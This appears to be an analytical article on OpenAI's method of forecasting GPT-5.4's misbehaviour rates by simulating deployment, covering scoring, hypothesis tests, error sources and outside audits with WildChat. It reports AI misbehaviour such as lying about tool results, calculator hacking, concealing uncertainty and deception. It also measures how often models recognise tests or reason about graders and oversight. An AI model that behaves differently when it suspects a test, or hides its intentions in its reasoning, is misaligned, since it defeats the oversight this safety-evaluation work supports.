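Williams and colleagues say the March 6 registration came before the release. But OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) is dated March 5, and the test period, which was to start seven days after release, began on March 12, which suggests the model was released on March 5. The one-day discrepancy matters less than the April revision, which changed the forecasts but not the categories, scoring rule or test period. The researchers made the final forecasts without knowing the outcomes, but by then the model had been in public use for more than six weeks.

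The revision did not improve every forecast. The system card's forecast for harassment was about 47 cases per 100,000 replies and the April forecast was 36.5, but the real rate was 63.4.

Both errors were found after the researchers had seen the outcomes. A programming mistake had made the Challenging Prompts baseline too weak, and a copying mistake in the no-change baseline had put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7.

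### Scoring one category

Suppose the grader flags K of N real replies and the forecast was a rate of p. The registered penalty is

−(1/N) × [K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)]

Predicting the true rate gives the lowest penalty on average. For rare behavior, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so the penalty is close to p − r ln p, where r = K/N is the real rate.

Take lying about tools, where a model misstates what a tool returned or invents a result. GPT-5.2 did this in 65.0 of every 100,000 replies. The simulation predicted 198.2 for GPT-5.4, and the real rate was 206.8. Per 100,000 replies, the simulation's penalty minus the no-change penalty is

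(198.2 − 65.0) − 206.8 × ln(198.2/65.0) ≈ −97.4

The negative sign means the simulation did better. The table gives the same calculation for seven of the 20 categories, with all figures per 100,000 replies.

| Behavior | Old model's rate | Simulation's forecast | Real rate | Difference in penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | −97.4 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | −10.3 |
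| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | −6.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | +7.6 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 | +13.8 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | +57.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | +99.6 |
| All 20 categories | | | | +64.6 |

The rule gives most weight to common behavior. The forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21, yet the rule penalized it less than the forecast for fabricated facts, which was too low by a factor of 2.5.

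### Results for the three hypotheses

The simulation had the lower penalty in 11 of the 20 categories, but its total penalty was higher. The researchers used a sign-flip test to check whether it was better overall. If neither forecaster is better, each category's difference in penalty was equally likely to have had the opposite sign. The test tries every combination of signs and calculates the share that favor the simulation at least as much as the actual result did. That share, the p-value, was 0.66, so the result did not support the main hypothesis.

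It was not supported at any earlier stage either. The March forecasts gave p = 0.64, and the April forecasts gave p = 0.20 before the corrections. The copying mistake accounts for the whole difference between April and the final result. With 74 as the old rate, fabricated facts would have counted as a 121-point win for the simulation instead of a 100-point loss, and the simulation would have been ahead in total.

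Williams and colleagues say that in practice they care more about the factor by which a forecast is wrong than about this penalty. By that measure, the simulation and the no-change forecast were almost equally accurate. We calculate from the published rates that the simulation was wrong by a factor of 1.75 on average (the geometric mean) and the no-change forecast by 1.80.

The simulation did better against Challenging Prompts, with a lower penalty in six of nine categories. Of the 512 possible combinations of signs, 24 were at least as favorable to the simulation as the observed result, so p was 0.047. The blind April analysis had given a p of 0.006, but it used the baseline with the programming mistake. Because the researchers corrected the mistake after seeing the outcomes, they say the final result should not count as confirmation of the second hypothesis.

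Their audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kind of misbehavior, as the third hypothesis predicted.

### Predicting the direction of change

In the best-known comparison, the real rate of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases over three releases. The simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of them (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in 7 (54%). The simulation was right for 84% of large changes when the count also included categories that have no Challenging Prompts.

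Coin tosses would get at least 12 of 13 right about once in 600 attempts, so the simulation clearly has some predictive power. But only four of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4, and the other nine are retrospective. The simulation got all four GPT-5.4 cases right, and the Challenging Prompts baseline got two. Three of the baseline's six misses across the 13 cases were ties on extremism, where no model failed any of the test prompts. On the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right eight times and the baseline nine times.

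The simulation also beat the no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 GPT-5.4 categories with large changes, but in only 3 of the other 9. This is less informative than it looks, because a no-change forecast is bound to do badly wherever there was a large change, and nobody knows before the release which categories those will be. OpenAI's summary of the research, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), emphasizes the large changes. Neither it nor The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* mentions that the main hypothesis failed.

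Selecting the cases by predicted change is more useful, because a developer has to decide what to do when the simulation predicts a large one. Based on the rounded rates, the simulation predicted that eight categories would differ from GPT-5.2's real rate by a factor of at least 1.5. Five moved in the predicted direction. The other three (harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking) were predicted to become rarer but became more common.

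### Why a correlation of 0.91 is a weaker test

Across 60 forecasts, 20 for each of three models, the logarithms of the predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91. Correlation is a much easier test to pass than comparison with the no-change forecast, which ended in a draw, although the 0.91 sounds better.

Because GPT-5.4's real rates ranged from 2 to 322 per 100,000, a forecaster who knew only that fabricated facts are common and extremist content is rare would get a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the no-change forecast, which uses no information about GPT-5.4. The correlation also ignores any bias that all the forecasts share, so it would be the same if every forecast were ten times too high.

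Comparing predicted and actual changes in rate removes the differences between categories. For GPT-5.4, the correlation between the predicted and actual changes from GPT-5.2's rate was only about 0.4, or about 0.7 without calculator hacking. Even these figures are slightly too high, because both changes start from the same measured rate, and any error in it makes them look more alike.

### Where the errors came from

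A forecast can go wrong because the simulation differs from the real product, or because people's conversations with the new model differ from those with the old one. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues ran a second simulation after the release, in which GPT-5.4 replied in conversations that people had really had with GPT-5.4. Let F be the original forecast, S the rate in this second simulation and R the real rate. Then

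F/R = (F/S) × (S/R)

F and S come from the same model and the same simulator, so F/S measures the effect of the changed conversations. S and R come from the same model and the same kind of conversation, so S/R measures the simulator's fidelity. The two errors can partly cancel. If the changed conversations raise a forecast by a factor of 2 and the simulator lowers it by a factor of 3, the forecast is too low by a factor of only 1.5.

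Most of the largest errors came from the simulator. With a perfect simulator, no forecast would have been wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was wrong by a factor of 21, so the simulator must account for a factor of at least 8. The researchers suspect that the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the real product, and they say they have since fixed this.

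Changes in the conversations over time may be harder to deal with. Rates often varied more from week to week for a single model than between one model and the next, though OpenAI was also adjusting the models' instructions during those weeks. The GPT-5.2 conversations ended on January 31, almost six weeks before the test period, and the researchers now think they should have used the most recent conversations.

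A developer can also reduce the effect of a consistent simulator error by using the simulation only to predict the change:

forecast = old real rate × (new model's simulated rate / old model's simulated rate)

For harassment, this gives 56.0 × 36.5/37.6, or about 54, which is closer to the real 63.4 than the simulation's 36.5. Over the nine categories with published figures, it lowers the average error from a factor of 1.48 to 1.39. Predicting no change gives an average error of 1.63. We already know these outcomes, so the idea needs a test on a later release.

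### How rare a new fault can be

The threshold in the third hypothesis depends on how many conversations the audit covers. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would notice any new fault that appeared at least ten times in the sample of 700,000, and that there would be at most ten kinds of new fault. They accepted a 5% chance of missing at least one kind, which allows 0.5% for each.

If a fault has a true rate of θ, it will appear λ = 700,000 × θ times on average. The chance that it appears fewer than ten times is approximately

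Σ e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!, for k from 0 to 9

This falls to 0.5% when λ = 20, so the threshold is 20/700,000, or about 2.9 in 100,000. If one appearance were enough, the zero-failure rule would give a bound of about 0.4 in 100,000. A fault just below the threshold would occur almost 300 times a day in a service that produced ten million replies daily.

The weak point is the assumption that the audit notices everything that appears ten times. If it needed 100 appearances, the threshold would be about 18 in 100,000. The only evidence about the audit's sensitivity is that it would have found calculator hacking in a simulation of GPT-5.1, the model in which this behavior first appeared. That fault was fairly common and the researchers already knew about it. They call this evidence limited. Planting faults of different kinds and frequencies among the replies would test the audit better.

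### Whether the AI model notices the simulation

Real conversations contain few of the clues that give a test away, and so they should reduce the distortion that comes from models recognizing tests. To check this, the researchers had GPT-5.2 produce replies in real use, in simulations and in traditional tests. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 then judged whether each transcript came from a test. Monitors also searched the model's reasoning for remarks about being in an alignment test and for any thoughts about graders or oversight. Williams and colleagues report these rates:

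| Source of transcripts | Judged to be a test | Mentions an alignment test | Thinks about graders or oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated replies | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 62% |
| Tests for cheating | 100% | 1.2% | 76% |
| SWE-bench | 100% | 0% | 29% |
| AIME | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |
| OpenAI's private question set | 98.9% | 0% | 0.8% |

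The judge relied mostly on obvious signs of a test, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Most of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

The simulated replies show slightly fewer signs of suspicion than the real ones. In an online discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, one commenter suggests this is because models sometimes suspect a test when a tool fails or a file has changed unexpectedly, which may happen less often in a simulation that doesn't imitate tools.

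This comparison was easier than a real forecast in one respect, because GPT-5.2 had written the earlier replies in the conversations it was continuing. An unreleased model has to continue conversations that an older model began, and it might detect that the earlier replies don't sound like its own. Li and colleagues found that judgements of realism depend on which model wrote a transcript, which suggests that this is worth testing.

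### Imitating tools

Simulation is harder for an agent, which may use tools hundreds of times in one task. The files and websites used in the original conversation may have changed since then, and an unreleased model with access to live systems could do the damage the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model simulate the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own employees. The second model had the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to online services. It could reuse a recorded response if the agent did the same thing as before, or run a harmless command on the copied code to see what happened.

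To measure realism, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated ending to the same session and asked which was real. Without the four aids, it picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time. With all four, it did so 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. The researchers had improved the simulator against this judge over eight rounds, while also making the judge stricter, so a judge that played no part in the tuning might be fooled less often. OpenAI also reports that the rates of misbehavior in simulated GPT-5.4 sessions were just about within the margin of error of the real ones.

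A stronger model may still detect flaws that GPT-5.4 missed. In December 2026 OpenAI warned that inconsistencies in simulated tool responses can show a model that a situation is artificial and influence its behaviour, even when the task comes from real use.

### Audits by outsiders

Outside auditors can't read ChatGPT's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users let researchers publish what they wrote in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Williams and colleagues regenerated the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations with each of three GPT-5 models. The resulting forecasts of misbehaviour were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in a given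 category 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended this to five models. Predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.65, and 95% of predictions were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. That is accurate enough to distinguish very common behaviour from very rare behaviour, but not to show whether a new model is 50% worse than the last one. Ranking the models within each category removes the differences between categories, and the predicted rankings had an average correlation of 0.57 with the real ones.

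Forecast errors were about 37 times larger for six kinds of agent-related misbehavior, such as lying about tools, than for the other categories. WildChat has little agent-related material. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting.

Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for deception and similar faults from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. The error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, as we might expect, since a grader that can't see a model's doubts has trouble telling whether the model hid them.

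Sheahan and Carroll also compared 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts, using GPT-5.4 to judge whether each reply was misaligned in any way. Eleven of these models also had scores from Petri, the automated auditing program, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 possible pairs in the same order. This is surprising because Petri invents scenarios to provoke serious misbehavior, while WildChat consists of ordinary chats. Both methods may detect a general tendency to behave well. Alternatively, common faults, such as making things up, may largely determine Petri's scores too, in which case the agreement would be weak evidence about serious misbehavior. GPT-5.4 may also have favored OpenAI's models. Replacing it with o3 hardly changed the order, but o3 is also an OpenAI model.

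### Errors that the comparison can't reveal

The forecast predicts how often the grader will flag a reply. If the grader makes the same mistakes before and after release, the predicted and measured rates can match and both be wrong. A grader that wrongly flagged one reply in 10,000 would add 10 cases per 100,000, which is more than the whole measured rate in five of the 20 categories. People would have to check a sample of its decisions, including some of the replies it passed. For deception, the grader also relies on the model's written reasoning, which future models might make harder to read or use to hide their intentions.

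The sample excludes some places where harm might occur: business accounts, conversations with attached files, and the temporary chats that people may prefer for sensitive requests. It also can't include things that people will do only with a more capable model. If a new release can run a laboratory robot, last month's conversations won't show what happens when users ask it to.

Deployment simulation also can't reliably detect very rare harms. A disaster that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. Researchers could oversample conversations that are likely to go wrong and correct for this afterwards, but that works only if they can identify those conversations. OpenAI puts the practical limit at about one case in 200,000 messages and continues to use adversarial tests for rarer harms.

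### Forecasts for later models

OpenAI has kept using the method. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published in April, called the method "still experimental" and said its estimates were sometimes significantly biased. The simulator had improved by July, when OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported that a simulation of GPT-5.5 in its own conversations was typically wrong by a factor of only 1.2. This figure measures the simulator's fidelity but leaves out the effect of changes in the conversations, so a real forecast will usually have a larger error.

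In the July card, OpenAI predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce about 40% more disallowed sexual content than GPT-5.5 and about 40% fewer bad responses on mental health. It compared simulations of both models so that shared errors would cancel. It counted a change as significant at the 10% level without correcting for the number of categories, so about one in ten categories with no real change would be flagged by chance. In its later safety report on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI cited a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

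OpenAI couldn't compare its GPT-5.5 forecasts with the real rates because it had changed its simulation too much by July. In April it predicted about 56 cases of harassment per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.5. In July it predicted 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol but found no significant difference between the two models, so most of the drop probably came from the change in how it measured harassment. To score an old forecast after such a change, OpenAI would have to keep the old grader and run it on the new model's conversations. It says it will prioritise checking its forecasts in future system cards.
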